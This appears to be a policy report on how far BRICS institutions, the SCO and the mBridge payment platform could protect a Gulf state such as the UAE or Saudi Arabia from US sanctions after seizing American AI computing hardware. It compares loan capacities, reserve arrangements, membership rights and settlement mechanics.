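The New Development Bank has its own treaty and members, and some members, such as Bangladesh, do not belong to BRICS. The five original BRICS countries signed the treaty in 2014 and opened the bank in Shanghai a year later to finance infrastructure and sustainable development.

The UAE subscribed $556 million of the New Development Bank's capital, which gives it about 1 per cent of the votes. Each of the five founders subscribed $10 billion. A member pays in only a fifth of its subscription, about $111 million in the UAE's case, and the bank can call for the rest if it can't repay its own creditors. The bank has made no promise to help the UAE in a crisis.

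Its loans are also small by Emirati standards. From 2016, when it began lending, to the end of 2024, the bank approved about $39 billion for some 120 projects, or a little over $4 billion a year. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 set a target of $30 billion, or $6 billion a year, for all members together. A year's lending at that rate would cover the Emirati central bank for little more than a week if outflows were $5 billion a week.

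The bank normally finances particular projects, such as a railway or a solar plant, and pays out the money as work proceeds. It can act faster in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it set up a $10 billion programme and lent governments $1 billion at a time for health care and economic recovery. A $1 billion loan would cover less than two days of the same outflow.

Washington would also have leverage over the bank, because the bank raises much of its money by selling dollar bonds. It planned to make 30 per cent of its loans in members' currencies by 2026, which would leave most in dollars and other major currencies. If it lent dollars to a blocked Emirati ministry, the American banks handling the payment would have to freeze it, and the bank could lose the accounts it needs to pay its bondholders. The treaty protects its assets from seizure in member countries, which do not include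 the United States. The bank halted new business in Russia in March 2022, although Russia was a founder with nearly a fifth of the votes.

BRICS leaders want the New Development Bank (NDB) to depend less on dollars. In September 2026 they encouraged it to lend more in local currencies and diversify its sources of funding, according to The Pioneer's *NDB crucial institution for promoting sustainable development* (2026). Yuan loans would pay for Chinese goods but do little to support the dirham's peg to the dollar.

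### The Contingent Reserve Arrangement

The five original BRICS members created the $100 billion Contingent Reserve Arrangement by treaty in 2014 to help each other in currency crises. Each central bank keeps its share in its own reserves and promises to supply dollars when another member needs them. China committed $41 billion; Brazil, India and Russia committed $18 billion each; and South Africa committed $5 billion.

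The UAE cannot draw on the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement today. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers said they were committed to letting interested new members join the arrangement voluntarily and according to each country's circumstances, India's public broadcaster reported (News On AIR, 2026). The leaders had used nearly the same words in Rio ten months earlier, which suggests that the talks had moved slowly.

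If the UAE did join, a drawing would work like a swap line:

1. The Emirati central bank would ask the arrangement's standing committee, on which the members' central banks sit, for a certain sum.
2. The countries supplying the money would vote on the request, with votes weighted mainly by the size of their commitments. China has about 40 per cent of the total voting weight, more than twice the share of any other member.
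3. If a majority approved, the other central banks would sell dollars to the UAE for dirhams at the market rate.
4. The UAE would later buy back the dirhams at the same rate and pay interest in dollars.

The treaty caps what each country can draw at a multiple of its commitment. China can draw half of its commitment, or $20.5 billion. Brazil, India and Russia can each draw their full $18 billion, and South Africa can draw $10 billion, twice its commitment. A member can draw only 30 per cent of its limit without a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency and usually attaches conditions. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the IMF's votes, the largest share of any country. It cannot veto an ordinary loan alone, but a host in dispute with Washington would need support from Europe and Japan to get one.

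The UAE would have to negotiate its own limit. Its economy is closer in size to South Africa's than to Brazil's or India's, so $10 billion is a more plausible limit than $18 billion. The table compares both limits and the bank's annual lending target with the UAE's reserves of about $260 billion.

| Possible source | Amount | Share of UAE reserves | Time covered at $5bn a week |
|---|---|---|---|
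| Reserve arrangement today | $0 | 0% | none |
| South Africa's limit, without an IMF programme | $3bn | 1% | 4 days |
| South Africa's limit, with an IMF programme | $10bn | 4% | 2 weeks |
| Brazil's limit, without an IMF programme | $5.4bn | 2% | 8 days |
| Brazil's limit, with an IMF programme | $18bn | 7% | 3.6 weeks |
| The New Development Bank's whole annual lending target | $6bn | 2% | 8 days |

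If Washington froze 80 per cent of the UAE's reserves, the country would lose the use of $208 billion. Borrowing as much as Brazil can from the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement would replace less than a tenth of that. Even this money would be unusable if the Emirati central bank were blocked, because the arrangement supplies dollars. An American bank would have to freeze any that Brazil or India sent to the central bank's account, and the UAE would still have to repay the loan.

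In Rio, the leaders began to address this weakness by welcoming a proposal to revise the treaty so that members could draw other currencies. A drawing in yuan would not go through New York, but nearly all of it would have to come from China, which can already offer the UAE yuan without a BRICS vote.

### Payment systems on paper and in use

BRICS members have discussed several ways for their banks to deal with one another without going through New York:

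- The Cross-Border Payments Initiative is meant to make it easier for members' banks to hold accounts with one another and settle trade in local currencies. The leaders who adopted BRICS's *Kazan Declaration* (2024) called it "voluntary and nonbinding". A year later they asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to continue the discussion.
- BRICS Clear would hold and transfer securities, as Euroclear does in Belgium. In Kazan the leaders agreed only to study whether it was feasible.
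- BRICS Pay is a project for retail payments and messages between banks. Its promoters showed it at a business forum in Moscow in October 2024, but a demonstration is far from a system that banks use every day.
- Linked CBDCs would connect the digital currencies of the members' central banks. India's central bank proposed this before the 2026 summit.

Organiser's *Highlights of BRICS Joint Declaration as India leads Global South* (2026) lists a "cross border payment mechanism" among the summit's main results. Organiser is an Indian weekly close to the ruling party and has an interest in presenting the summit as a success. There is no sign yet of a common BRICS system carrying commercial payments.

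The UAE does have payment links with individual countries. In July 2023, a month before the BRICS invitation, the Emirati and Indian central banks agreed on a framework for settling trade in dirhams and rupees. Indian Oil, a state refiner, soon used it to buy about a million barrels of Emirati crude with rupees. An Indian bank can take part by opening a rupee account for an Emirati bank, and the payment doesn't have to pass through an American bank. The Emirati seller then holds rupees, which it can easily spend in India but in few other places. The Indian bank could also withdraw if Washington threatened it with secondary sanctions.

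### Iran and the UAE in New Delhi

During the war with Iran, BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement after one member, Iran, attacked another, the UAE. They met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, a few days after Iran had renewed its attacks, but "differing views among some members" prevented a statement (Saaliq, 2026, *BRICS ministers fail to issue a joint statement over differences on conflict*). The UAE wanted the group to condemn Iran, while Iran wanted it to name the United States and Israel as having started the war (The Wire, *Iran UAE deadlock precludes joint statement at BRICS foreign ministers meeting*).

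The leaders faced the same dispute at their summit on 12 and 13 September. By then American and Iranian forces had resumed strikes on each other after a lull in August. According to Jacob (2026) in *BRICS*, two days before the summit Iran still insisted on an explicit reference to the attack on its territory as a breach of the UN Charter, while the UAE wanted recognition of Iran's attacks on Emirati sovereignty. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, led the Emirati delegation.

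India, as chair, found a text that both Iran and the UAE could accept. Its officials borrowed wording from earlier SCO and G20 declarations to avoid naming countries, according to Ahmad's *How India Bridged Iran-UAE Divide To Secure BRICS Joint Declaration* (2026). "Recalling our respective national positions", the leaders expressed "deep concern" about the escalation and called for "maximum restraint", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration 2026, bridges Iran-UAE divide on West Asia* (2026). The reference to national positions let Iran and the UAE sign the same paragraph and keep opposite accounts of the war.

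The leaders also called for the protection of civilians and civilian infrastructure. That could cover Emirati ports, desalination plants and data centres, but it would apply equally to Iranian power stations. The leaders did not blame Iran in that sentence for the damage it had done to the Emirati facilities.

The wording was weaker than what Iran had obtained a year earlier in Rio, where the leaders, including the UAE's representatives, condemned the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a violation of international law, though they did not name the United States or Israel. Once Iran was also firing at the UAE, a fellow member, neither country could get the group to condemn the attacks on it. Missiles had hit the UAE for months and the facts were hardly in doubt, but the group still could not agree on who had fired them. This is a discouraging precedent for a Gulf host, because a takeover of American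 compute would be a much less sympathetic case.

On sanctions, the leaders opposed "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist measures" inconsistent with international law, in a sentence that RIA Novosti's *Участники саммита БРИКС в декларации выступили против односторонних санкций* (2026) quotes in Russian. Ahmad's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026) notes that they raised the issue without naming the United States. The sentence has the same condition about international law as the Rio text. It does not commit any government to ignore a US sanctions list or to compensate a bank that ignores one.

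### Political backing without money

Support from large countries could be valuable to the UAE even without a loan, and the New Delhi summit offers some evidence of this. Sheikh Khaled met the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, on the first day, in the two countries' highest-level contact since the war began, according to Dunya News' *Iran and UAE back joint BRICS statement urging restraint in war* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Khaled meets Iranian President at Brics summit* (2026) reported that they discussed regional issues and opportunities for peace. For a country under missile attack, meeting its attacker face to face could be worth more than a line in a declaration. BRICS would not provide such a meeting in a dispute with Washington, because the United States is not a member.

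The UAE has received stronger backing from individual members than from the group. On 15 May, as the foreign ministers' meeting was failing, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called the attacks on the UAE "unacceptable in any form" during a brief stop there (The Express Tribune, 2026). Modi could be blunt because he spoke only for India. India's trade with the UAE and the millions of Indians who live there gave him reason enough to speak, regardless of BRICS membership.

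Backing at the United Nations could be more useful. Russia and China can veto any Security Council resolution, so Washington could hardly obtain a UN asset freeze like the one it obtained against Libya. But they hold the veto as permanent members of the council, so they could use it for a country outside BRICS, and they might choose not to use it for the UAE. In 2011 all five BRICS countries of the time sat on the council, and in February all five voted to freeze the assets of Gaddafi and his family. When the council extended the freeze to Libya's central bank and wealth fund in March, South Africa voted in favour and the other four abstained. The UAE could expect more sympathy, because Libya was not a BRICS member and its ruler was killing civilians, but the votes show that these governments do not oppose every freeze on principle.

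BRICS support might also influence countries outside the group. If several large economies called sanctions on the UAE illegal, the European governments that joined the freeze on Russia might hesitate to take part, and the UAE could keep using its euros and pounds. But those governments would have their own reasons to object to a takeover, since their companies also own equipment and data in foreign data centres. They would probably pay more attention to how the host had treated foreign companies than to a BRICS declaration.

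Political support helps a Dubai importer who owes money for rice only if a bank will make the payment despite the threat of secondary sanctions. A friendly government could arrange this by directing payments through a bank that has little dollar business to lose. China has used the Bank of Kunlun this way for Iran, and it could do the same for the UAE without asking any other BRICS member to agree.

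## Saudi Arabia's unanswered BRICS invitation and Gulf partnership in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Saudi Arabia was invited to join BRICS in August 2023, along with the UAE, and has neither accepted nor declined. Both countries are only dialogue partners in the SCO, which lets them attend some meetings. Neither the BRICS invitation nor the SCO partnership obliges foreign governments to help them against US sanctions. These ties might still be worth having, because they require almost nothing to maintain and a Gulf state could try to turn them into firmer commitments in a crisis.

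### Three years without an answer

BRICS asked the invited countries to reply by 1 January 2024. That day, as Russia took over the chair, Vladimir Putin announced five new members, including Saudi Arabia. Saudi state television reported the same, but Saudi media soon removed the news, according to Stuenkel and Treadwell's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Why Is Saudi Arabia Hedging Its BRICS Invite?* (2024). Two weeks later a Saudi minister said the kingdom was still considering the invitation. At the end of January South Africa's foreign minister declared that Saudi Arabia had joined, but in early February a Saudi official source told Reuters that the kingdom had not yet responded (Al Arabiya, *Saudi Arabia not yet responded to BRICS invitation, Saudi official source says*).

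Saudi Arabia has kept attending BRICS meetings without joining. In October 2024 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman skipped the Kazan summit, and his foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, came for the last day and offered a closer partnership but not membership. In April 2025 a deputy foreign minister went to a BRICS meeting in Rio de Janeiro. By then the BRICS website listed Saudi Arabia as a member. When Reuters asked Brazil, that year's chair, about the listing, Brazil's foreign ministry referred the question to Riyadh.

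The Reuters report, which TimesLIVE carried in May 2025, gives the best account of why Saudi Arabia had not joined BRICS. Two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy said the kingdom had not joined. One of them and a diplomat said it did not want to risk angering the United States. Trump was due in Riyadh the following week. The two governments were negotiating nuclear and technology deals, and Washington was preparing to offer an arms package worth well over $100 billion. In January, Trump had threatened BRICS countries with 100 per cent tariffs if they created or backed a currency to replace the dollar.

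Saudi Arabia still had not formally joined BRICS when it took part in the leaders' summit in Rio that July (CFR, *The BRICS Summit 2025*, 2025). In September 2026 Prince Faisal represented the crown prince at the New Delhi summit (Jambi, *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit*, 2026). He told the meeting that his country's security, territory and resources were "non-negotiable" and that the Gulf monarchies rejected any attack on them "regardless of the pretexts or labels" (Arab News, *Saudi national security, resources ‘non-negotiable,’ Prince Faisal tells BRICS*, 2026). He also met the Indian, Vietnamese and Bahraini foreign ministers on the sidelines (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi FM Meets Indian, Vietnamese, Bahraini Counterparts on Sidelines of BRICS*, 2026).

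As of December 2026, Saudi Arabia attends BRICS meetings as an invited country but is not a member, and it has not announced that it accepts the invitation to join. Five weeks before the New Delhi summit, Arab News' *India's BRICS presidency faces serious challenges* (2026) did not list Saudi Arabia among the newer members. The article is not a government statement, but a Saudi newspaper would be unlikely to miss its own country's accession. Saudi Arabia is also not one of the BRICS "partner countries", a lower rank that the group introduced in Kazan.

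### The case for staying undecided

Saudi Arabia gives up almost nothing by leaving the invitation open while it waits to see whether BRICS becomes more useful or the United States less so. Robert Mogielnicki, of the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, told Reuters that the Saudis would keep "double-dipping" for as long as they could. He thought they expected more from the United States than from BRICS membership, at least in the short term. China buys more Saudi oil than any other country, while the United States supplies weapons and chips, so Riyadh has reason to avoid offending either.

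The contribution on Saudi Arabia in the CFR memo adds that membership could make the kingdom look like part of a bloc and narrow its freedom to deal with each country separately. By attending without joining, the kingdom can take part in the discussions "without the obligations of formal bloc membership". But BRICS imposes hardly any obligations, so Riyadh mainly avoids the appearance of having chosen a side and the tariffs that Trump might impose in response.

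The UAE's experience suggests that this caution has gained Saudi Arabia little so far, at least in chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, although the UAE was a BRICS member and Saudi Arabia was not. Staying out may have helped the kingdom in talks on arms or nuclear power, where Washington has more discretion and the terms are harder to compare.

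By not joining BRICS, Saudi Arabia gave up a say in the group's statements. In New Delhi, the UAE could withhold agreement on wording about the war, while Prince Faisal could only give a speech. That power matters to a country with a dispute to settle inside the group, but much less in a dispute with Washington.

Indecision might also give Saudi Arabia more leverage in Washington, if American officials are willing to offer something to keep the world's largest oil exporter out of BRICS. The Saudi analyst Aziz Alghashian told Reuters that his country "feels like they have the leverage" and is enjoying the position. That leverage lasts only while the invitation is unanswered, because once Saudi Arabia joined, it could no longer threaten to do so.

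### What the delay costs BRICS

Stuenkel and Treadwell consider Saudi Arabia's failure to answer its invitation damaging to BRICS. The delay has embarrassed the members, drawn attention to how informal and nonbinding the group is, and confused outsiders, many of whom wrongly describe Saudi Arabia as a member. Stuenkel and Treadwell suspect that unease over Riyadh's silence and Argentina's refusal to join contributed to the group's reluctance to define its new "partner" status.

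They also argue that membership looked like a move against the West because Russia planned to reduce the dollar's role and BRICS had invited Iran. The delay, they say, exposed this drawback, which BRICS leaders prefer to deny. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, often says that the group is "against no one", but Riyadh would have had little reason to hesitate if Washington saw it that way. Since the kingdom has suffered no penalty for its silence, other governments may copy it.

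That harm is modest, since a larger membership would not have made the New Development Bank or the BRICS reserve fund much richer. It could still matter later if Saudi Arabia wanted Brazil or India to take risks for it, because their governments had seen it keep its distance while membership was inconvenient.

### Joining in the middle of a crisis

If Saudi Arabia took over the American compute in Humain's data centres and OFAC blocked the kingdom's largest banks, Riyadh could announce that it accepted the 2023 BRICS invitation. The original deadline would be years past, but the members still welcome Saudi ministers and would probably treat the offer as open if they wanted the kingdom in. But BRICS works by consensus, so a member that feared being drawn into the dispute could ask for more time, and Iran could ask for something in return for its consent.

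Even if Saudi Arabia accepted the BRICS invitation immediately, it would gain no more than the UAE already has, and it would receive no money. It would have to negotiate its entry into the New Development Bank and the reserve fund separately, while its banks were losing dollars. Steffen Hertog of the London School of Economics told Reuters that BRICS was useful for airing grievances but not coherent enough to provide "public goods" such as currency cooperation or security. Joining might bring American tariffs on top of the sanctions.

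The invitation would be more useful before sanctions began, when Saudi Arabia could warn that a freeze would push it into BRICS permanently. An American president might dislike the publicity, but the Treasury would have less reason to worry, because membership would not move any Saudi payments away from New York. A warning about oil sales or the currency of Saudi reserves would be more serious, and Saudi Arabia could give it whether or not it joined BRICS.

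Saudi Arabia's strongest claim on a BRICS country is its oil trade with China. It is China's main supplier, or close to it, and the two governments signed a comprehensive strategic partnership in 2022. China would have reason to keep buying that oil whether or not Saudi Arabia had answered the BRICS invitation issued in Johannesburg. Saudi Arabia has therefore given up little protection by not joining, since membership has not gained the UAE much.

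### How the Gulf states became SCO partners

The SCO has admitted India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus since 2017 and now has ten members. It began with border security and counter-terrorism and later took up trade and finance. But BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says it "has relatively few actual operations".

Five Gulf monarchies are dialogue partners of the SCO. The organisation's leaders approved Qatar and Saudi Arabia at the Dushanbe summit on 16 and 17 September 2021, and Bahrain, Kuwait and the UAE in Samarkand on 15 and 16 September 2022, according to the database of IPD, a Pakistani institute. An approved country becomes a partner only when it signs a memorandum with the SCO.

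- Saudi Arabia's cabinet approved its memorandum in March 2023.
- The UAE signed in Goa during a foreign ministers' meeting on 4 and 5 May 2023, as UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Granted Dialogue Partner Status in Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2023) records. Its ambassador to India signed for it.
- Kuwait's status also dates from 5 May 2023.
- Qatar and Bahrain completed the process too. All five were on the list of 15 partners that the SCO (2026) gave in March.

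The Emirati ministry presented the new status as part of building "balanced and diversified partnerships". The list of partners supports that modest reading, because it has included Turkey, a NATO member, since 2013. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation* describes the status as "limited cooperation".

### What a partner may attend, propose and vote on

The SCO's *Regulation on the Status of Dialogue Partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2008) gives a dialogue partner rights only in the fields named in that country's memorandum. In those fields, the partner may attend ministers' meetings and working groups, speak, and receive unrestricted documents. It may also circulate its own papers if the members consent. It takes no part in drafting or signing the organisation's documents, and its vote is only advisory.

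The table compares those rights with the rights of the two higher ranks. Mongolia and Afghanistan are the only observers, and Afghanistan's seat has been empty since 2021.

| | Full member | Observer | Dialogue partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summits | Takes part | Attends open sessions | No right to attend, but members may invite it |
| Ministers' meetings | Takes part in all | Attends open sessions | Attends those in its agreed fields |
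| Decisions | Can block nearly all | No vote | Advisory vote in its agreed fields |
| SCO documents | Drafts and signs | Neither | Neither |

China Daily's *New SCO dialogue partners* (2023) lists regional security, trade and investment, energy and IT among the agreed fields of cooperation for the countries that became partners in May 2023. It does not list banking or payments. An Emirati delegate could probably raise US sanctions under "trade and investment", but a member that disliked the subject would have grounds to object.

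If Washington froze Emirati assets, the UAE's most promising step under the regulation would be to ask for a special meeting of SCO and partner ministers, which the members would have to agree to hold. Iran, a full member that has fired missiles at the UAE for much of 2026, could refuse, and so could India if it wanted to protect its relations with Washington. Any meeting would end in a signed protocol recording what the ministers had agreed, but the protocol would not oblige a Chinese or Kazakh bank to keep an Emirati account open.

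A partner can leave by sending a notice to the secretary-general, normally with immediate effect. The members can also expel a partner that acts against the organisation, its decisions or the principles of its charter. Taking over American property would be unlikely to lead to expulsion. But because a government can leave so easily, Washington can infer little from the partnership about what that government would sacrifice for it, or what anyone would sacrifice in return.

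Gulf rulers don't seem to treat the SCO as a priority. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *SCO Summit Concludes with Declarations but No Economic Breakthrough* (2026) lists the leaders of seven non-member countries who attended the September 2026 summit in Bishkek, none of them from the Gulf. Ukraine has an interest in playing down a summit of Russia's partners, but the guest list is easy to check.

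### No duty of defence, even among members

The SCO's charter does not commit members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, as NATO's treaty does. A 2007 treaty among the members provides only for consultations when one of them feels threatened. In Bishkek the leaders again declared that the SCO was not a military-political bloc and was not directed against other states. Their prime ministers repeated in October that it was not directed against other states, according to Xinhua's text of the communiqué.

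SCO members have even fought one another. In September 2022, Kyrgyz and Tajik forces fought a border battle that killed about 100 people while both presidents were at the SCO summit in Samarkand. In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. No other member had a duty to help either side.

In September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, an SCO member, signed a mutual defence agreement that treats aggression against one as aggression against both. The agreement is separate from the SCO and is the closest thing to a defence guarantee between an SCO country and a Gulf state, but it covers armed attack and not financial sanctions such as asset freezes. Pakistan depends on IMF loans and Saudi deposits to support its own currency, so it could not replace dollars that Saudi Arabia lost to sanctions.

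The SCO once gave political cover to a government that wanted US forces to leave. In July 2005 its leaders called on the US-led coalition in Afghanistan to set a date for leaving its bases in Central Asia. Later that month Uzbekistan told the United States to vacate the Karshi-Khanabad air base within 180 days. US forces had left by November, and Washington did not freeze Uzbekistan's reserves.

This is the best precedent for the view that the SCO could protect a Gulf host, but its relevance is limited. Uzbekistan was a full member, and the whole group had an interest in fewer American bases nearby. Uzbekistan was ending permission to use a base, and American forces took their equipment home. A Gulf host would be in a similar position if it told OpenAI to remove its operations, but not if it kept the chips. Kyrgyzstan also joined the 2005 appeal but kept hosting an American base until 2014,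 so even a member that signed such a statement did not treat it as binding.

SCO leaders and prime ministers oppose unilateral coercive measures that contravene the UN Charter and other international rules, which leaves the same loophole as the BRICS declarations. *SCO Summit Delivers Institutional Reform but Leaves Development Bank Unsettled* (Bland, 2026) reports that the leaders in Bishkek also condemned the strikes on Iran. The condemnation offered support to a member, and no partner had helped to write the text.

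### Merging the partner categories

At their summit in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, SCO leaders decided to merge observers and dialogue partners into a single status, "SCO partner" (Report, *SCO countries decide to create single status of 'SCO Partner'*, 2025). The change could help the Gulf states slightly if the new status includes observers' access to leaders' meetings. It could also leave all partners with the narrower rights that dialogue partners have now.

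A year later in Bishkek, the members signed a protocol of charter amendments that includes the new category, according to BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026). All ten members must ratify the protocol before it takes effect, which may take a while. A year after the members signed an agreement in Tianjin to set up a new security centre, IPD could find only two ratifications, by Belarus and Kyrgyzstan. For now the old categories remain, and Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit* still lists the five Gulf states as dialogue partners.

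The Bishkek package also included a concept for regional data-processing, computing and AI centres. A host country cut off from American chips might find the project attractive, but it is still only a concept, and SCO members are themselves short of advanced chips.

### The development bank

An SCO bank has been under discussion since 2010. SCO leaders took a political decision in Tianjin to create one with "interested" members. China has driven the talks since then and co-chaired several rounds in 2026. Delegates from 20 countries attended the May round in Bishkek, and the SCO (2026) reported 28 countries at the Shenzhen talks a month later.

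The bank still has no founding agreement, capital or launch date. When Bland wrote about the Bishkek summit, the members were negotiating over who could join, who would run the bank and where it would be. Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan both want to host it. China would probably supply most of the capital, so the smaller members care a great deal about how votes are shared (The Times of Central Asia, *SCO Economic Ambitions Outpace Agreement*, 2026). Yang, writing in the South China Morning Post, cites an expert who thinks at least one key member may be less keen than the others.

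A sixth round of talks ended in Islamabad on 8 December with a promise to continue. Pakistan's finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, said the next stage should be to finalise a memorandum for signature and open negotiations on the bank's founding agreement (Ansari, 2026, *sco development bank consultative meeting concludes*). Those negotiations had therefore not begun fifteen months after Tianjin.

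Partner status alone would not give a Gulf state the right to borrow from the SCO bank. Under the 2008 regulation, a partner's financial role in any SCO project depends on a separate agreement for that project, and the bank will have its own membership rules. Those rules may well be generous. Partner countries took part in the Islamabad round, where delegates came from 29 countries, more than the SCO's members, observers and partners combined. The New Development Bank is an encouraging precedent, since it admitted the UAE before BRICS did.

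The bank's other shareholders would probably want the UAE and Saudi Arabia to join because they are among the few possible members with capital to spare, and Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan need roads and power lines. A Gulf state that joined would first have to pay in its share of the capital. In a crisis, it would be asking to borrow from a bank it had expected to help finance.

Some participants want a bank that could lend to countries under sanctions. Belarus's prime minister, Alexander Turchin, has called for long-term finance "without political conditions". According to DKNews' *SCO discusses launch of new bank for major development projects*, Kazakhstan wants the members to pay in capital partly in local currencies, which would leave the bank less exposed to the US financial system. But China and India trade heavily with the West and would not want American banks to refuse the new lender's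 business. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also leads, put its work in Russia and Belarus on hold, even though Russia was one of its largest shareholders.

The sums would be small in any case. If the SCO bank lent $6 billion a year, the New Development Bank's recent target, and a tenth went to a Gulf host, the host's $600 million would cover less than a day of outflows at $5 billion a week. The SCO's only working financial body, a network of member states' banks called the Interbank Consortium, isn't much bigger. In Tianjin, Xi Jinping promised it 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, spread over several years and several countries.

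The New Development Bank made its first loans two years after its founders signed the treaty. At that pace, if SCO members signed a treaty for their own bank in 2027, it would start lending in 2029, when the first chips at Stargate UAE would be three years old.

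## How a payment crosses mBridge and who controls the platform

A payment on mBridge's shared ledger doesn't pass through New York, so Washington can't stop it by closing a correspondent account. Washington can still threaten the banks at both ends with sanctions, and the large international banks that have used mBridge need dollars for their other business. A Gulf state that relied on the platform would also have to stay on good terms with the People's Bank of China, whose currency accounts for nearly all the traffic.

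The central banks of Hong Kong and Thailand began the experiment that became mBridge in 2019. The central banks of China and the UAE joined in 2021, along with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based organisation owned by 63 central banks. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024. According to *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20260920)* (kiffmeister, 2026), it told the *Financial Times* that it had completed its trial on 13 May 2025 and was no longer a participating member. The UAE's central bank is still a member.

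### One payment from Dubai to Shanghai

Suppose an importer in Dubai owes a factory in Shanghai 3.7 million yuan for pumps, and one dirham buys 1.85 yuan. The payment would follow the design in BIS's *Project mBridge* (2022), which the four central banks helped produce.

1. The importer gives its bank 2 million dirhams. The bank asks the Emirati central bank for the same amount in digital dirhams and pays for them from its reserve account, through the ordinary domestic payment system. The central bank makes its checks and puts the digital dirhams in the bank's wallet on mBridge.
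2. The Emirati bank looks for a bank that will sell it e-CNY, the digital yuan of the People's Bank of China. The two agree on an exchange rate outside the platform. The seller may be the factory's own bank.
3. Both banks check the transaction against the sanctions and money-laundering rules that apply to them. They do this outside the platform too, and attach the result to the transaction as a pass or a fail.
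4. The Emirati bank commits its 2 million digital dirhams. The software waits until the other bank commits 3.7 million e-CNY, then moves both amounts at once. If one side doesn't commit, neither amount moves. Bankers call this "payment versus payment".
5. The Emirati bank sends the e-CNY to the factory's bank, which makes its own checks before accepting.
6. The factory's bank hands the e-CNY back to the People's Bank of China, receives ordinary reserves in exchange and credits the factory's account.

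The Chinese bank that sold the e-CNY still has 2 million digital dirhams. It can't redeem them, because only banks in the UAE may exchange digital dirhams for reserves at the Emirati central bank. It could pass them to a branch in Abu Dhabi, if it has one, but then the branch would have dirhams to get rid of. In normal times a Chinese buyer of Emirati aluminium might want them. If Washington had frozen the UAE's reserves and the dirham looked likely to fall, the Chinese bank might refuse to sell e-CNY for dirhams or demand a much better rate.

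mBridge removes some of the work in a cross-border payment and leaves the rest to the banks:

| Task | Dollar payment through correspondents | Payment on mBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the money | Entries in the books of banks in New York | Entries on the shared ledger |
| Banks in between | Usually one or two | None |
| Pricing the currency | The banks agree on a rate | The banks still agree on a rate |
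| Finding the currency | The payer's bank needs dollars in New York | The payer's bank needs e-CNY from another bank |
| Sanctions screening | Every bank in the chain | The banks at each end |

Fewer steps make the payment faster. An employee of a large Chinese state bank told Shanghai Securities News, in *数字人民币借“桥”出海提速* (2026), that the bank's quickest mBridge payment took seven seconds and that the platform cut costs by more than half. The usual route takes one to three working days. Speed helps exporters in normal times, but a country under sanctions would care more about whether the payment arrives.

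### The 2022 pilot and the shortage of currency

The central banks tested the platform with real money from 15 August to 23 September 2022. Twenty commercial banks took part, five each from mainland China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE. The central banks issued $12 million in digital currency, and the commercial banks used it for 164 transactions worth $22 million. Most were payments for corporate customers, but all the dirham transactions were between banks.

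Banks hardly used the platform to exchange currencies. Only 32 of the 164 transactions were exchanges, and they were worth about $750,000 in total. Exchanges involving the dirham came to 19,000 dirhams, or roughly $5,000, so the pilot barely tested the fourth step of the Dubai importer's payment.

The BIS report gives several reasons. Some central banks wanted their currency off the platform by the end of each day, which left little time to sell it. The domestic payment systems were open at the same time for only a few hours. The platform also had no way to determine exchange rates, so banks had to agree on them elsewhere first. Many banks found it easier to get foreign currency through their existing balances at correspondent banks. Thai banks obtained e-CNY with help from the Thai arm of ICBC, a Chinese state bank, although that arm was not in the pilot.

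mBridge, which was meant to replace correspondent banks, therefore still needed them to supply the currency. Participants used only 41 of the 150 possible cross-border pairings, mostly between banks that already did business together. A newly sanctioned Emirati bank could reach every bank on mBridge directly, but it would have trouble finding one willing to sell it yuan.

China has begun to fix the pricing problem for a few currencies. Since 30 November 2026, banks that agree a currency trade on China's interbank market have been able to settle it automatically on mBridge. 信報財經新聞's *中銀透過mBridge完成離岸人民幣兌港元即期交易* reports that Bank of China (Hong Kong) calls this the first link between that market and the platform. Ten institutions settled about 43 million yuan ($6 million) on the first day, according to 金融界's *工商银行、中国银行等10家银行首批落地外汇交易直通货币桥结算 首日规模约4300万元* (2026). All ten were Chinese banks or their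 branches and subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Macau. They traded yuan, Hong Kong dollars and Macau patacas, but no dirhams.

### Who runs the ledger and what they can see

In June 2024 the project reached what its members called a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough functions for real use. During the pilot, the whole ledger had run in one data centre cloud in Hong Kong. The HKMA, Hong Kong's monetary authority, announced that each of the four founding central banks now had a validating node (a computer that checks and confirms transactions) in its own jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Project mBridge reaches minimum viable product stage and invites further international participation* (2024), other central banks and their commercial banks could join under a common legal framework and make real payments.

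Commercial banks can run nodes too, but theirs don't vote on whether a transaction is valid. The central banks' nodes do this with a procedure called Dashing, which BIS's *Project mBridge Update* (2023) describes as Byzantine fault tolerant. That means the ledger stays correct even if some validators go offline or send false information. Procedures of this type normally require

n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of validators and f is the number that can fail. With four validators, f is 1. If validators have equal weight, any three can keep the ledger running, but two can halt it by refusing to take part. Mainland China and Hong Kong have two of the original four, so Beijing could probably halt the ledger if it could direct both. The UAE and Thailand could do the same together. A fifth validator would make no difference, because f would still be 1.

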